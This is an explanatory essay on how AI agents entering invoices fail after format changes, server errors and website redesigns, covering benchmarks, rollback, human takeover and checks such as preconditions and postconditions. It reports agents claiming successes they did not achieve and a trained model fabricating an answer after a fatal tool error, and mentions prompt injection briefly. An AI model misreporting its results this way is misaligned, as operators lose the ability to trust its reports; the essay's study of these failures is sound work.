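# Rollback and human takeover when AI agents meet new formats, new errors and unfamiliar websites

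## What can change while the task stays the same

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task in steps: it observes a screen or the output of a software tool, chooses an action, observes the result and chooses again. Companies use agents for office work that people used to do at a keyboard. Microsoft, for example, lists data entry and invoice processing among the uses of the screen-operating agents that customers can build in its Copilot Studio. An agent can do a job correctly for months and then fail even though the job is the same. A website's owner may have moved a button, a supplier may have bought new accounting software, or a server may have begun to return an error that the agent has never encountered. Whoever is responsible for the agent then has to notice the change, undo what the agent did after it, get the work done another way and decide when the agent can start again.

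### The agent's loop

*Computer use tool*, Anthropic's documentation for developers who want its model Claude to operate a desktop, describes a loop. The developer's program sends the model an instruction and a list of available actions, such as taking a screenshot, clicking at a coordinate or typing a string. The model requests one or more of these actions, and the program carries them out and returns the results, usually with a new screenshot. This repeats until the model answers without requesting an action or the program reaches its limit on the number of rounds. OpenAI's guide describes much the same loop, with a limit of twenty replies in the sample program.

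The model requests actions in the browser and receives only text and images in return. Sometimes it requests several actions before receiving either. Claude may request a click, some typing and a screenshot in one batch, in which case the typing goes into whatever field the click selected. Screenshots can also go out of date. One of OpenAI's sample programs checks a button's position again just before clicking, because the page may have changed since the program approved the click. Anthropic also warns developers that Claude sometimes proceeds as if an action had succeeded without checking the result.

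Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, write the loop formally. Let $q$ be the instruction, $a_t$ the action at step $t$ and $o_t$ the observation that follows it. The history before step $t$ is

$$h_t = (q, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1}),$$

and the model chooses its next action with probability $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's trained parameters. The new action and observation then join the history, $h_{t+1} = (h_t, a_t, o_t)$. So every observation stays in the history and bears on every later choice, which is why errors compound. A program that sorts photographs can misread one and start afresh with the next. An agent that misreads an invoice total at step 3 carries the wrong total into step 4, and if a confirmation page shows the total at step 9, the agent may well compare the wrong number with its own wrong number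 and find that they agree.

A task class is a set of jobs with the same goal and the same test of success. An input is out-of-distribution when it is unlike the inputs the agent has already met in training, testing or use. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the label to any mismatch between training and deployment conditions, but notes that the label alone does not identify the mechanism that changed. This is a serious limitation for someone running an agent, because a strange number format, a failing server and a button with a new function are all out-of-distribution but call for quite different responses.

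### Three changes to one invoice job

Suppose an agent enters supplier invoices into a company's web portal. It opens each invoice PDF, enters the supplier, date and amount in a form, and presses Save to store a draft. It then compares the draft with the PDF and presses Submit, which sends the invoice to the accounts department for payment. The task succeeds if each invoice is in the portal exactly once, with the right details. The agent has entered several hundred invoices this way, all from suppliers who write amounts in the English format, such as 1,250.00.

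Then a German supplier sends an invoice for 1.250,00 euros, which is one thousand two hundred and fifty. Software that strips out commas before reading a number turns this into 1.25, and software that strips out all punctuation turns it into 125,000. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a paper on a Greek language model, reports this kind of mistake in the code that scored the model's answers, which read 114.200 as 114.2 and would have turned 3,5 into 35. The mistake affected only 5 of 1,100 answers, but no test suite in English could have exposed it. The portal accepts 1.25 as a valid amount, so no warning appears and the agent reports that it has entered the invoice. This is a silent failure, a run that the agent reports as successful although it did not do the task correctly.

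Whether a number format such as 1.250,00 is out-of-distribution depends on whether it is compared with the model's training data or with the inputs the deployed agent has handled. Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) report in *1,729 vs. १७२९* that this format makes up about 6.6% of the formatted numbers in large training corpora, against 63% for the English format. The model was therefore certainly trained on it, although much of the training text with digits grouped by points consists of internet addresses rather than amounts. The deployed system, including any code between the model and the form, has never handled it. An operator who rents a commercial model cannot inspect its training data, so the agent's test set and its log of past runs are more useful for judging whether a format is new.

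Dates cause the same problem. *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models* (Gómez and Sánchez, 2026) uses synthetic Spanish invoices on which the same date can appear as "12 de enero de 2021", "12/01/2021" or "12.01.2021". A portal that uses the American date format would read "12/01/2021" as December 1. But an agent can still handle an unfamiliar document. Given examples from three invoice templates, the two models in the study scored above 96% on three other templates, on a measure that accounts for both wrong and missing fields.

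After the agent presses Submit on a correct draft, the page hangs and then shows a timeout message. The agent cannot tell from the message whether its action took effect. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) distinguishes three possibilities: the request may have failed before the server acted on it, it may still be running, or it may have gone through without being visible yet. Pressing Submit again completes the job if the request failed, but otherwise creates a second invoice. Checking the list of submitted invoices may not settle the question, because lists can lag behind. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), a study of duplicate actions by agents, one simulated service takes up to three minutes to show a new post. The rules the study gives to some of its agents include that a timeout does not mean the action failed, and that an agent should involve a person or report the result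 as uncertain if it cannot establish what happened to an irreversible action.

Other new errors are easier to handle because the message contains the remedy. Lv and colleagues include, for example, a notice that one ID is deprecated and the agent should use another. They also include tools that return an empty value without warning. According to them, the agent must distinguish anomalies that call for a different approach from failures after which it should decline the task. The timeout doesn't fit either description well, because the agent cannot know whether there is anything left to do.

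Finally, the portal's owner releases a redesign. The menu is in a new place, the form has two tabs, and Save now also submits. Most of these changes are common in the history of the web, which *TimeWarp* (2026) recreates for testing with six versions of each website from different eras of design, keeping the tasks and data fixed. A redesign matters to agents because many read the DOM (Document Object Model), the tree of elements from which a browser builds a page, as well as the picture on the screen. Software engineers had already met this problem with recorded test scripts for websites. *SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) cites research finding that these scripts break mostly because elements have moved or changed their identifiers, and seldom because a function has been removed.

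A script usually stops when it cannot find the button it needs, but an agent can look for another that fits. Microsoft advertises that its tool continues working when buttons or screens change. Customers want this if the Save button has only moved, but continuing is a mistake if the button has a new function. For example, if Save now sends the invoice, an agent that presses it to store a draft will send an invoice it has not yet checked.

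Lv and colleagues call this kind of change, in which a familiar name has altered behaviour, a semantic conflict, and distinguish it from surface drift, in which the name changes but the function stays the same. *StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a mild version on its test websites, where some buttons that used to respond to a single click require a double click, with a written notice on the page in one variant and no notice in another. An agent that clicks once only selects the button, sees that nothing else has happened, and can try again, whereas the new Save gives feedback only after the invoice has gone.

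Bai and colleagues divide each turn of the loop into perception, action selection and execution. The invoice problems fall into the same three groups: problems with what the agent sees, with what an action means, and with whether the action takes effect.

| Change | What the agent sees | What the action means | Whether it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount in the form 1.250,00 | Familiar digits, unfamiliar punctuation | As before | As before |
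| Timeout after Submit | An error in place of a confirmation | As before | Unknown |
| Redesign in which Save also submits | Moved fields, the same word on the button | Save now sends the invoice | Yes, earlier than the agent intends |

A new format, a new error and a new site structure are therefore not tied to one stage each. A redesign alone could affect all three stages if it also added a pop-up window that intercepts clicks. How much each kind of change impairs an agent has to be measured. For the person who has to catch the change, the stage it affects (the column) matters at least as much as the kind of change (the row). Reading the page more accurately will catch a moved field, but not a Save button that looks the same as last week's and now does something different.

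### Changes that belong to a different problem

The task stays the same in all three examples. Chen and colleagues treat a job as the same across two versions of a website only if four conditions hold. The goal must stay the same, and so must the entities that matter to it, here the suppliers and their invoices. The website must still offer every function the job requires, and the test of success must be equivalent. If the finance department also asks the agent to approve payments, the goal has changed, and the agent needs new instructions and new tests even if the screens look familiar.

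Whether the redesigned portal leaves the task the same depends on what the draft was for. If the draft was only for the agent's convenience, the task is unchanged, because the agent can check the form before it presses Save. If company policy requires a second person to review each draft before submission, the portal has dropped a function that the task needs. The agent can't restore that function, so somebody has to change the policy or the portal.

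Users also change their goals while an agent is working. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) study this case in *Revisable by Design* and distinguish it from the older problem of a fixed goal in a changing environment. The invoice agent has the older problem, but some of their analysis also applies to it.

This section covers changes that nobody designed to mislead the agent. It leaves out prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in a web page or image in the hope that the agent will obey them. Anthropic trains Claude to resist prompt injection and runs automatic classifiers over screenshots to flag it. The problem needs separate treatment because an attacker studies the defences and adapts to them, while a supplier with new accounting software does not.

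### The agent's context and the state of the world

Suppose the agent has pressed the new Save button on an invoice for 1.25 euros. Zhai and colleagues separate what might be undone into two layers, the agent's context and the world state. The context, which they call the agent's epistemic state, is the history $h_t$ together with the beliefs and information the agent has drawn from it. The world state is everything outside the agent that its actions have altered. The context can always be returned to an earlier point because it is data: the program deletes the latest entries, and the model chooses its next action as though they had never existed. Notes the agent has stored elsewhere, for instance in a skill library of procedures learned from earlier runs, need separate attention. The time and computation already used cannot be recovered.

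An agent's actions differ in how far they can be undone. Reading a database changes nothing, and the agent can delete a file it has just created. After a mistaken email it can only send a correction, and a settled payment may be impossible to reverse. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes along these lines. A better model does not help with the payment, because the payment has already taken effect outside the agent.

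Resetting the context alone can therefore make things worse. If the program deletes the last ten steps but leaves the portal as it is, the agent has no record that it submitted anything. It will fill in and save the form again, and the company will have two invoices.

Dealing with a mistake starts with detection, which means recognising that conditions have changed or that a run has gone wrong. Either can happen without the other, since an agent may read an unfamiliar template perfectly or do damage by clicking a familiar button. A checkpoint is a saved record of the agent's context, its environment or both that a run can return to. Rollback means restoring a recorded earlier state. An operator may roll back a run, a system such as a database, or the agent itself, so it helps to specify which one each time. *AgentRewind* (2026) presents a design that restores context and environment together,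 then gives the agent information from the abandoned attempt to help it avoid repeating the mistake.

Some authors use "rollback" even more broadly. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, counts undoing a completed payment as rollback. But the company cannot restore the supplier's bank account to its earlier state. It can only compensate, which means taking a new action to offset an effect it cannot exactly reverse. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives the example of sending a cancellation message after a mistaken notification. For the invoice, compensation might be a request to withdraw it or, if the money has moved, a second payment for the difference, with both the error and the correction remaining in the accounts.

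Escalation means passing a decision or a whole task to a stronger model or to a person. The person may only need to answer a question, such as whether an invoice for 1.25 euros looks right. In a takeover, the person operates the agent's session directly. Cloudflare (2026) offers this for agents that get stuck at a login page or another unexpected obstacle. Someone joins the live browser session, fixes the problem and returns control to the agent, a step called the handback.

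An agent's context can also become outdated when a person takes over. According to OpenAI's help page for ChatGPT agent, the system takes no screenshots while the user controls the browser, which protects passwords. When the agent resumes, it tries to continue from where it left off, although the user may have changed a good deal in the meantime.

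## Measuring what a changed page, format or error costs an agent

To measure how much a change lowers an agent's performance, a tester gives the agent the same tasks before and after the change and keeps everything else the same. If the invoice agent enters 90 of 100 invoices correctly in the old portal in May and 80 of another 100 in the new portal in June, the June invoices may have been harder. So the tester needs a copy of each version of the portal, a way to reset both to the same data before every run, and a program that checks the portal's records instead of relying on the agent's report.

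Chen and colleagues built SkillShift-Bench along these lines. Besides setting four conditions for treating a task as the same across two versions, they checked by hand that the scoring program rejects near misses, such as a form the agent filled in but never saved. They also checked that the task can still be finished in every altered version, because otherwise an impossible task might be counted as the agent's failure.

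Language models do not choose the same actions every time, so some results will change even if the website does not. Suppose that, out of $n$ tasks, the agent completes $b$ only before the change and $c$ only after it. The measured cost is

$$\frac{b-c}{n}.$$

If an agent completes 90 of 100 invoices before a redesign and 80 after it, its success rate falls by ten percentage points. It may have failed on ten invoices it had completed before, or failed on 18 and completed eight it had previously failed. In the second case, chance probably explains many of the changed results, and the tester should run both versions several more times before blaming the redesign.

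He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SCAFFOLD*, give an idea of how large this background variation can be. They ran three agents with skill libraries on WebArena, a widely used set of 812 tasks on self-hosted websites, and repeated the tasks seven days later. Success fell by 1.3 to 2.7 percentage points, although nobody had deliberately changed anything. Deliberate changes lowered success only slightly more, by 1.8 to 3.8 points for random delays of up to three seconds before each action and by 2.1 to 4.4 points for shuffling the hidden labels of page elements, such as ids. Subtracting the seven-day drop leaves less than two points for each agent.

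The SCAFFOLD agent's performance dropped least in every comparison. Its skills identify each element by purpose, such as "the search input", and locate it on the page at run time, so changing the element's id does not affect them. All three agents used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model.

### Altered pages and altered clicks

Bai and colleagues tested larger disturbances in StressWeb. They had an AI system generate ten websites, including a shop, a calendar and an email manager, with 149 tasks in total. Each model attempted every task under seven conditions, with at most 100 actions per attempt. After each action, a program inspected the page and recorded which checkpoints the agent had passed, such as reaching the right page or completing a required field. Scores are the share of checkpoints passed, so an agent that completes a form but never saves it still gets partial credit.

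| Condition | What changes | Checkpoints passed (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Nothing | 53.9% |
| DOM noise | Hidden, decoy and fragmented elements in the page's code | 49.9% |
| Failed actions | Clicks and text entries fail at random, with probability 0.35 | 46.2% |
| Visual disorder | Rotated, resized and displaced elements | 45.8% |
| Pop-ups | Windows interrupt the task | 43.0% |
| Double click, with notice | Some buttons need two clicks, and the page explains this | 31.3% |
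| Double click, no notice | Some buttons need two clicks, without explanation | 26.2% |

The averages cover eight models: GPT-5.2 and o4-mini from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google, and the Chinese models GLM-4.6V and Qwen3-VL-235B. They are calculated from the individual models' scores and differ by up to half a point from the averages in the paper's text.

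Graduate students passed every checkpoint under all seven conditions. They needed 7 actions per task on the clean sites and about 10 when actions failed at random. The agents averaged 62 actions on the clean sites and 91 under the unannounced double-click rule, often because they were stuck. In 58% of clean runs, the agent took the same action at least twice in a row. Under the double-click rule this rose to 96%, and one agent took the same action 92 times in a row.

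These agents were already doing poorly before anyone changed the page, so it is hard to tell from their losses how much an agent that has entered several hundred invoices correctly would lose. Such an agent might lose less because it is more capable, or more because its success rate starts higher and can drop further.

The written notice helped surprisingly little. The double-click rule lowered scores by almost 28 points when it was unannounced, and explaining it on the page recovered only five of them. The benefit also varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.5 gained ten points from the notice, GPT-5.2 gained between five and six, and GLM-4.6V gained almost nothing. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had scored within a point of each other on the clean sites, so an operator could not have told from those scores that Opus 4.5 copes much better with an announced change.

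Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released stronger models since these tests, so a current agent would probably score higher under every condition. The figures are more useful for comparing kinds of change than for predicting how often a current agent will fail, though the order of the changes by how much they lower scores could also be different now. For example, if a model looks at the page again after a click has no effect and then tries something else, the double-click rule should lower its score far less than it lowered the scores of the models tested.

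### Artificial changes and real redesigns

Few websites require a double click, so the rule is a poor imitation of a redesign, but it does test whether an agent gives up an assumption about the page that is no longer true. Bai and colleagues also acknowledge that they mostly applied their changes one at a time, whereas the invoice portal's redesign combines several.

SkillShift-Bench includes real redesigns. Its 355 tasks run on GitLab, where programmers store and discuss code, on Magento, which runs online shops, and on the publishing system WordPress. Chen and colleagues let four skill-learning methods build a skill library on an older version of each site, and then introduced three kinds of change:

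- A contextual shift replaces the site with a later or different version. GitLab goes from version 12.0.0, released in 2019, to 16.0.6 from 2023, Magento goes from 1.9.3 to 2.4.6, and WordPress gets a new visual theme.
- A perceptual shift restyles the page and alters its DOM, for instance by removing an attribute that a skill uses to find a button.
- An execution shift covers the page with a pop-up that blocks every click until the agent closes it.

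The models were DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Average success was 40.97% without a perceptual or execution shift, 35.23% with the perceptual shift and 18.69% with the execution shift. The share of skill calls that failed rose from 9.83% to 16.70% and 27.60%. However, each of these averages combines the old and new versions of the sites, which hides the cost of the redesigns themselves. Averaging the four methods separately for each version brings it out:

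| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| No further change | 46.4% | 35.5% |
| Perceptual shift | 41.1% | 29.4% |
| Execution shift | 22.0% | 15.4% |

Moving to the new version lowered the agents' scores by 10.9 points, about twice the 5.3-point drop from artificially restyling the old one. Testing only on restyled pages would have badly underestimated the effect of the redesigns. The pop-up caused the largest drop, 24.4 points, even though Chen and colleagues used the mildest of their three schedules, in which the pop-up does not return once the agent has closed it.

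Part of the 10.9-point drop may occur because the newer versions are harder to use, rather than because they changed. SkillShift-Bench has no human baseline to test this. Failing skills also explain less of the drop than the benchmark's name suggests. ASI, a method that stores skills as small programs, called a skill only 0.18 times per task on the old versions and 0.10 times on the new ones. Most of those calls worked, but its success rate still fell from 54% to 42%. The model mostly operated the sites without using skills, and did so less successfully on the new versions.

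*TimeWarp* includes a human baseline. Its 231 goals involve an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, and its developers modelled the six versions of these sites on archived pages. People completed 97.1% of the tasks on every version, so the versions were about equally hard for them. For agents, the hardest version depended on how they were shown the page. Qwen-3 VL 8B succeeded on 20.4% to 27.8% of tasks when it read the page's HTML, and did best on the oldest version. When it used screenshots with numbered labels, it succeeded on 2.6% to 21.4% and did worst on the oldest version. Old pages tend to have simple code but awkward layouts, such as a search box at the bottom or a long article without a table of contents.

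Training on a single version could make an agent more fragile. Qwen-3 4B completed 18.8% of the tasks on the fifth version before any additional training, but only 9.7% after training on the first version alone. That training raised its score on the first version by just one point. Training on the first five versions instead raised success on the unseen sixth from 23.0% to 29.7%. These are small models with low scores, and a large commercial model may behave differently. But a company that tunes an agent to its own portal has reason to keep copies of the portal's earlier versions for training and testing.

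### Changed formats and failing servers

A new format alone often does little harm. Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, to use software tools that look up places and do calculations. They then replaced the structured data that a tool normally returns with a Markdown table or a raw text log, and the trained models still performed well with both.

Gómez and Sánchez's results for documents suggest the same, with scores above 96% on unfamiliar invoice templates. But if 4% of fields were wrong and the errors were independent, about one invoice in nine would have a mistake in its supplier, date or amount. Their study measured only reading, so it cannot show how many of these mistakes an agent would notice before pressing Submit. An unfamiliar layout is also a somewhat different problem from an unfamiliar number format, such as 1.250,00.

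Errors cause more trouble. *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) places a proxy, a program that relays web traffic, between agents and the websites of three existing benchmarks. The proxy can delay a page, replace it with an error message or hold back the scripts that make its buttons work, all without changes to the agent or the website. An operator could test an invoice agent this way on a copy of the portal.

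With GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the WebArena agent completed 12.4% of its tasks when there were no faults, 5.3% with server errors and 3.7% with network errors. On WebVoyager, a benchmark that uses live websites, a different agent completed 42%, 30% and 2%. The WebArena agent mostly gave up when it met faults. It took about 13 actions per task without faults and three with them, and under network errors it immediately reported tasks as infeasible. This scores poorly on a benchmark, but if a portal is down, the operator often wants an early and honest report.

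Kara and colleagues then told the agents to refresh the page after a temporary error. Under network errors, this instruction almost doubled the success rate on WebArena, to 7.1%, and raised it to 41% on WebVoyager, recovering nearly all of the loss. It did not help on the third benchmark, REAL, where the agent completed four of 112 tasks instead of five.

Refreshing is harmless while an agent is only reading a page, but if the invoice agent refreshes after a timeout on Submit, the browser may send the invoice again. An operator who copied the instruction from the experiment could therefore raise both the agent's completion rate and the number of duplicate invoices.

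Some of the damage depended on the software around the model. The agents on WebArena and REAL control the browser through the Playwright library, and they did noticeably worse when scripts loaded more than five seconds late. The WebVoyager agent uses Selenium instead, and its results declined only when the delay exceeded 30 seconds. Testers should therefore run the complete system the company will use, because results for the model alone may not carry over.

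Training on examples of recovery seems to help agents recover from failures. In the journal version of *WAREX*, Kara, Faisal and Nath (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on runs in which an agent recovered from a failure, and the model's recovery rate rose by a relative 88.9%. That could mean a rise from 9% to 17% or from 45% to 85%, so the gain's value to an operator depends on the starting rate.

Lv and colleagues found that training a model to imitate recorded runs can make it worse at handling changed tools. They trained one model this way and another by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and receives a reward for a correct answer. In tests where a tool responded that it was obsolete and named its replacement, the reinforcement-trained model switched to the new tool. The imitating model tended to treat the message as confirmation that its call had worked, and continued with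 its original plan. Its accuracy fell by about 45 points compared with unchanged tools, whereas before this training the drop was only 8.5 points. Lv and colleagues suspect the cause is that all the recorded runs were successful. A model that imitates such runs never has to check a tool's response to see whether its last action succeeded.

When a tool returned nothing and gave no warning, both trained models did worse, and the problem grew as training went on. An empty list of submitted invoices might have the same effect, because the agent would have to suspect an unreported error.

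In one of their changes, which resembles the new Save button, a tool kept its name but multiplied a value by 0.1 instead of 0.5. The reinforcement-trained model adapted better, while the model trained by imitation more often went back to the old factor. But the tool's description stated the new rule, and a Save button usually has no description. A mistake in the sandbox also doesn't send anything to an accounts department, so the test cannot show whether an agent would check what Save does before using it on a real invoice.

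### Failures that agents report as successes

An operator can deal with a failed task fairly easily if the agent reports the failure. In StressWeb, agents ended each run by declaring the task done or failed, and Bai and colleagues compared these declarations with the actual state of the website. Even on the clean sites, agents claimed more successes than they had achieved. The gap was widest under the double-click rules, where real successes fell sharply but claimed successes fell much less. In the worst case, agents claimed 5.3 times as many successes as they achieved, so at least four in five of those claims were silent failures.

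The ratio is high partly because real successes had become rare, and it would be far lower for an agent that completes most of its tasks. But an operator can't tell from the reports alone whether successes have become rare. If a redesign made the invoice agent fail on most invoices, its messages might look much the same as in a good week.

Lv and colleagues tested an extreme case in which a required tool returned a fatal error and no other tool could replace it, so the right response was to decline. The model declined 12.2% of the time before training and at most 0.3% of the time after imitation training, when it instead answered as though the error message were an ordinary result. The reinforcement-trained model often noted that the tool seemed to be unavailable, then made up an answer anyway. The researchers attribute this to its rewards, which were designed on the assumption that every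 problem had a solution and so gave it no incentive to stop.

Adding training examples in which an unrecoverable error ends the run largely fixed the problem, and the imitating model then declined 99.2% of the time. Adding examples of recovering from errors had almost no effect, leaving the rate at 1.7%. An agent that is good at getting around errors may therefore still be bad at recognising errors it cannot get around.

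Chen and colleagues examined Magento tasks that GPT-5 mini had completed before a change and failed after it. Under the artificial changes, the agent usually got stuck in a loop until it reached the step limit, in 9 of 10 failures after restyling and 26 of 29 with the pop-up. After the real redesign, this happened in only 6 of 13 failures. The other runs ended sooner, typically on the wrong page or with a wrong answer. These are small numbers from one website and one model, but they suggest that real redesigns may produce failures that are harder to notice.

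In one of these tasks the agent had to add up the payments for the last five completed orders. On the old version it opened the order list and found the correct total in five steps. On the new version it took one action, reported an outdated figure and stopped. An alarm for runs that reach the step limit would have caught most of the failures under the artificial changes, but it would have missed this run, which was shorter than the successful one.

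## Writing checks that catch a changed page, record or error

A rule as simple as "open the order list before reporting a total" would have stopped the Magento run that ended after one action. Such a rule is ordinary program code that compares something observable, such as a page heading, an amount or a count of actions, with what the operator expects. It needs no access to the model's internals, so an operator can use it with a rented model.

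These rules naturally belong in the program that carries out the model's requests. In *WebFovea* (2026), a design for web agents, the model has no direct access to the browser, and a single function performs every action. A rule inside that function applies even if the model has misinterpreted the page.

### Before the agent acts

A precondition is something that must be true before an action goes ahead. Before the invoice agent presses Save, the program could check that the heading reads "New invoice", that the form has the same fields and labels as last week, and that each field shows the value the agent meant to type.

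The redesigned portal fails this precondition check because the form now has two tabs, which is partly luck. If the owner had changed only what Save does, every label would still match and the check would pass. The check also misses the German amount, which is in a normal form, and the timeout, which happens after the click.

It is probably better to check only the part of the page that the procedure uses, but to check it exactly. A check on the whole page will fail whenever the owner changes a banner, and staff will soon learn to ignore the failures.

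Skill libraries need preconditions too. Chen and colleagues point out that an agent chooses a skill at run time, so it may call a working procedure where it no longer applies. An operator could store the form's version with each skill and require a match before the agent uses the skill. According to the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), developers rarely track versions this way for stored tool use.

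### Locators that repair themselves

Software testers use recorded scripts that replay a person's clicks and find each button or field with a locator, such as its id, visible text or position in the DOM. In *Why Do Record/Replay Tests of Web Applications Break?*, Hammoudi (2016) ran recorded tests on 453 versions of eight web applications and classified 1,065 breakages. Locators accounted for 73.6% of them. Another 15.2% involved values, for example when a menu option had disappeared or a new field was compulsory.

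A broken locator may select the wrong element instead of producing an error. In one of Hammoudi's examples, a test selects "Male" on a registration form by clicking the third element. If a developer removes the name field at the top, the third element becomes "Female" and the test selects it. The test fails only some steps later, when an expected warning does not appear.

Many testing tools now repair locators automatically, which the industry calls self-healing. *AI-powered software testing tools* (2024) found the feature in 32 tools, 57% of those it reviewed. Kluge and Stocco (2025), in *Web Element Relocalization in Evolving Web Applications*, explain how a leading algorithm, Similo, does it. Similo stores the properties of the original element $T$ while the locator still works. When the locator fails, it compares $T$ with every element $C$ on the new page:

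$$S(T,C)=\sum_i c_i \cdot \mathrm{sim}(T_i, C_i).$$

Here $T_i$ and $C_i$ are the values of property $i$, such as the visible text, and $\mathrm{sim}$ runs from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The weight $c_i$ is 1.5 for properties that tend to stay the same, such as name and text, and 0.5 for less stable ones, such as position. Similo returns the element with the highest score.

But some element always has the highest score, even if the right one is gone. When Zoom redesigned its homepage in late 2022, the "Join" button's HTML tag changed. "Sign Up Free" had the old tag and a similar position, so Similo selected it instead.

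Kluge and Stocco measured how often Similo found exactly the right element after a locator had broken. It did so in 79.6% of cases when the two versions of a page were one to five years apart, and in 95.8% when they were four months apart. Tuning the properties and weights raised the four-month figure to 98.8%. If a redesign breaks six locators on the invoice form and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one locator attaches to the wrong element is about 23% at 95.8% accuracy and 7% at 98.8%. The four-month tests used only homepages, and a form with a net amount and a gross amount side by side may well be harder.

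Some designs are safer. Kluge and Stocco's own software warns the developer when the best score is low. *Beyond LLM-based test automation* (2026) describes a tool that tries a fixed list of alternatives for each element and, if none matches, marks the step as failed and saves a screenshot. *Erratum* (2021) proposes updating locators whenever the page changes, before any script runs, which would also give someone a chance to review the new matches. But even a perfect locator would not protect the invoice agent, because the correct Save button now submits.

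### Checking the data

People who extract data from websites had the same problem in the 1990s. Their programs, called wrappers, pulled fields such as prices out of a page, and after a redesign they often kept producing output that contained the wrong text. An ordinary regression test compares today's output with a stored copy. Kushmerick (1999) explained in *Regression Testing for Wrapper Maintenance* that this does not work for wrappers, because a site's content changes as well as its layout. His program instead compared general features of the output, such as the number of words and the density of digits. On 27 sites it did substantially better than ordinary regression testing.

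Lerman, Minton and Knoblock, in *Wrapper Maintenance* (2003), added patterns learned from correct output. A street address, for instance, usually starts with a number and a capitalised word. Their program ran the same queries every seven to ten days and compared the new results with the last correct ones, using the statistic

$$q=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{(t_i-e_i)^2}{e_i}.$$

$t_i$ is the number of new values that match pattern $i$, and $e_i$ is the number expected from past results. The program raised an alarm if $q$ was too large to be plausible by chance, or if none of the learned patterns matched.

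In 438 comparisons over ten months, the program caught 35 of 37 real changes and raised 13 false alarms, so about a quarter of its alarms were false. One false alarm came from a stock-price site, because most prices had fallen on the day the program learned its patterns and most rose on the day of the test. Another came from a site that had started to write "sq km" instead of "km2". Lerman and colleagues count that as a false alarm because the wrapper still worked, but someone who enters invoices would want to know if the way units are written had changed.

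The method works on batches, so it can miss a single German invoice. Suppose 18 of every 20 past amounts had the form 1,250.00. If only three of the next 20 do, this pattern alone adds $(3-18)^2/18 = 12.5$ to $q$, which is a strong signal. If one German invoice reduces the count to 17, the pattern adds less than 0.06. So the operator also needs a rule for each invoice, for example to hold any amount whose printed punctuation differs from the English format. The rule has to check the text on the PDF, because the German punctuation is lost once the amount is converted to 1.25.

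A schema check is the most common rule for a single record. The schema lists the required fields and the type and range of each. For example, it might require the amount to be a positive number and the currency to be one the company uses, so an amount of 1.25 euros would pass.

Checking that the totals add up is better but not reliable. Let the invoice show a net amount of 1.050,42, tax of 199,58 and a total of 1.250,00. The two faulty ways of reading these numbers give different results:

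| How the software reads the amounts | Schema | Net plus tax equals total | Matches the purchase order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strips commas: 1.05 + 19,958, total 1.25 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Strips all punctuation: 105,042 + 19,958, total 125,000 | Passes | Passes | Fails |

In the second row, every amount is exactly a hundred times too large, so the amounts still add up. Only the comparison with the purchase order, the company's record of what it agreed to pay, catches both errors, because the expected amount does not come from the invoice.

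This comparison also has gaps. Some invoices have no purchase order. And if suppliers are allowed to deliver and bill in parts, the company may reject only invoices that exceed the order, so 1.25 euros would pass again. Comparing the quantity and unit price on each line is safer.

Dates allow a similar check. If a portal reads 12 January as 1 December, a rule against future invoice dates will catch the mistake in January, but not if the invoice arrives at the end of the year.

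### After the agent acts

A postcondition is something that must be true after an action finishes. *AppAgent-Claw* (2026), a system that replays recorded workflows, can check whether the button or field needed for the next step has appeared. This is a good test of navigation, but it is weak evidence that the portal has stored an invoice.

In *EchoPath* (2026), a model compares screenshots taken before and after each step and labels the step as succeeded, progressed, pending or blocked. The model is warned not to accept an edit merely because the requested text is visible. This is sensible, since a field that wrongly reads "11,250.00" also contains "1,250.00". The "pending" label is useful when a page hangs after the agent clicks Submit, because a yes-or-no check would count that step as a failure.

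Screenshots can show a change that the website never saved. *GUITAR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that test software, detects such cases by leaving the page and returning, and by reloading it. The invoice program can likewise reopen the draft and read the saved values, but it should compare them with the purchase order, not with the agent's own reading of the PDF.

The program should also look for unwanted changes. *LegacyWorld* (2026), which tests agents on older business software, defines each task by its initial state, goal state, allowed changes and forbidden side effects. For Save, the goal is one new draft, and the forbidden side effect is any increase in the number of submitted invoices. This check catches the new Save button the first time the agent presses it. One unchecked invoice has already been submitted by then, but the program can stop before the second if it runs the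 check after every invoice rather than at the end of the day.

After the timeout, the postcondition check can be inconclusive because the list of submitted invoices may be out of date. The program should record the invoice as unresolved and leave it alone until someone finds out what happened.

### Changed tools and unknown errors

When an agent sends requests to a software tool instead of clicking on a page, the operator can check each request against a contract. *ToolContractGate* (2026) links each approved tool to a particular version of its specification. It can reject a request that omits a required field, names a tool other than the one in the contract or declares stronger side effects than the contract permits. It does not cover a server whose behavior changes while its published description stays the same.

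*When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) addresses the case where a new release of a tool may accept the same request but send the result to a different place or make it visible to more people. It proposes examining the code that would handle the request. This is practical for a company that runs its own tools, but a customer of someone else's invoice portal cannot see that code.

A model can sometimes repair a rejected request without a person's help. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) has the model make a constrained repair, for example when a parameter has a new name, but the paper assumes that the tool still does the same thing. An operator who cannot assume this should let the model repair requests that only read data and have a person review the rest.

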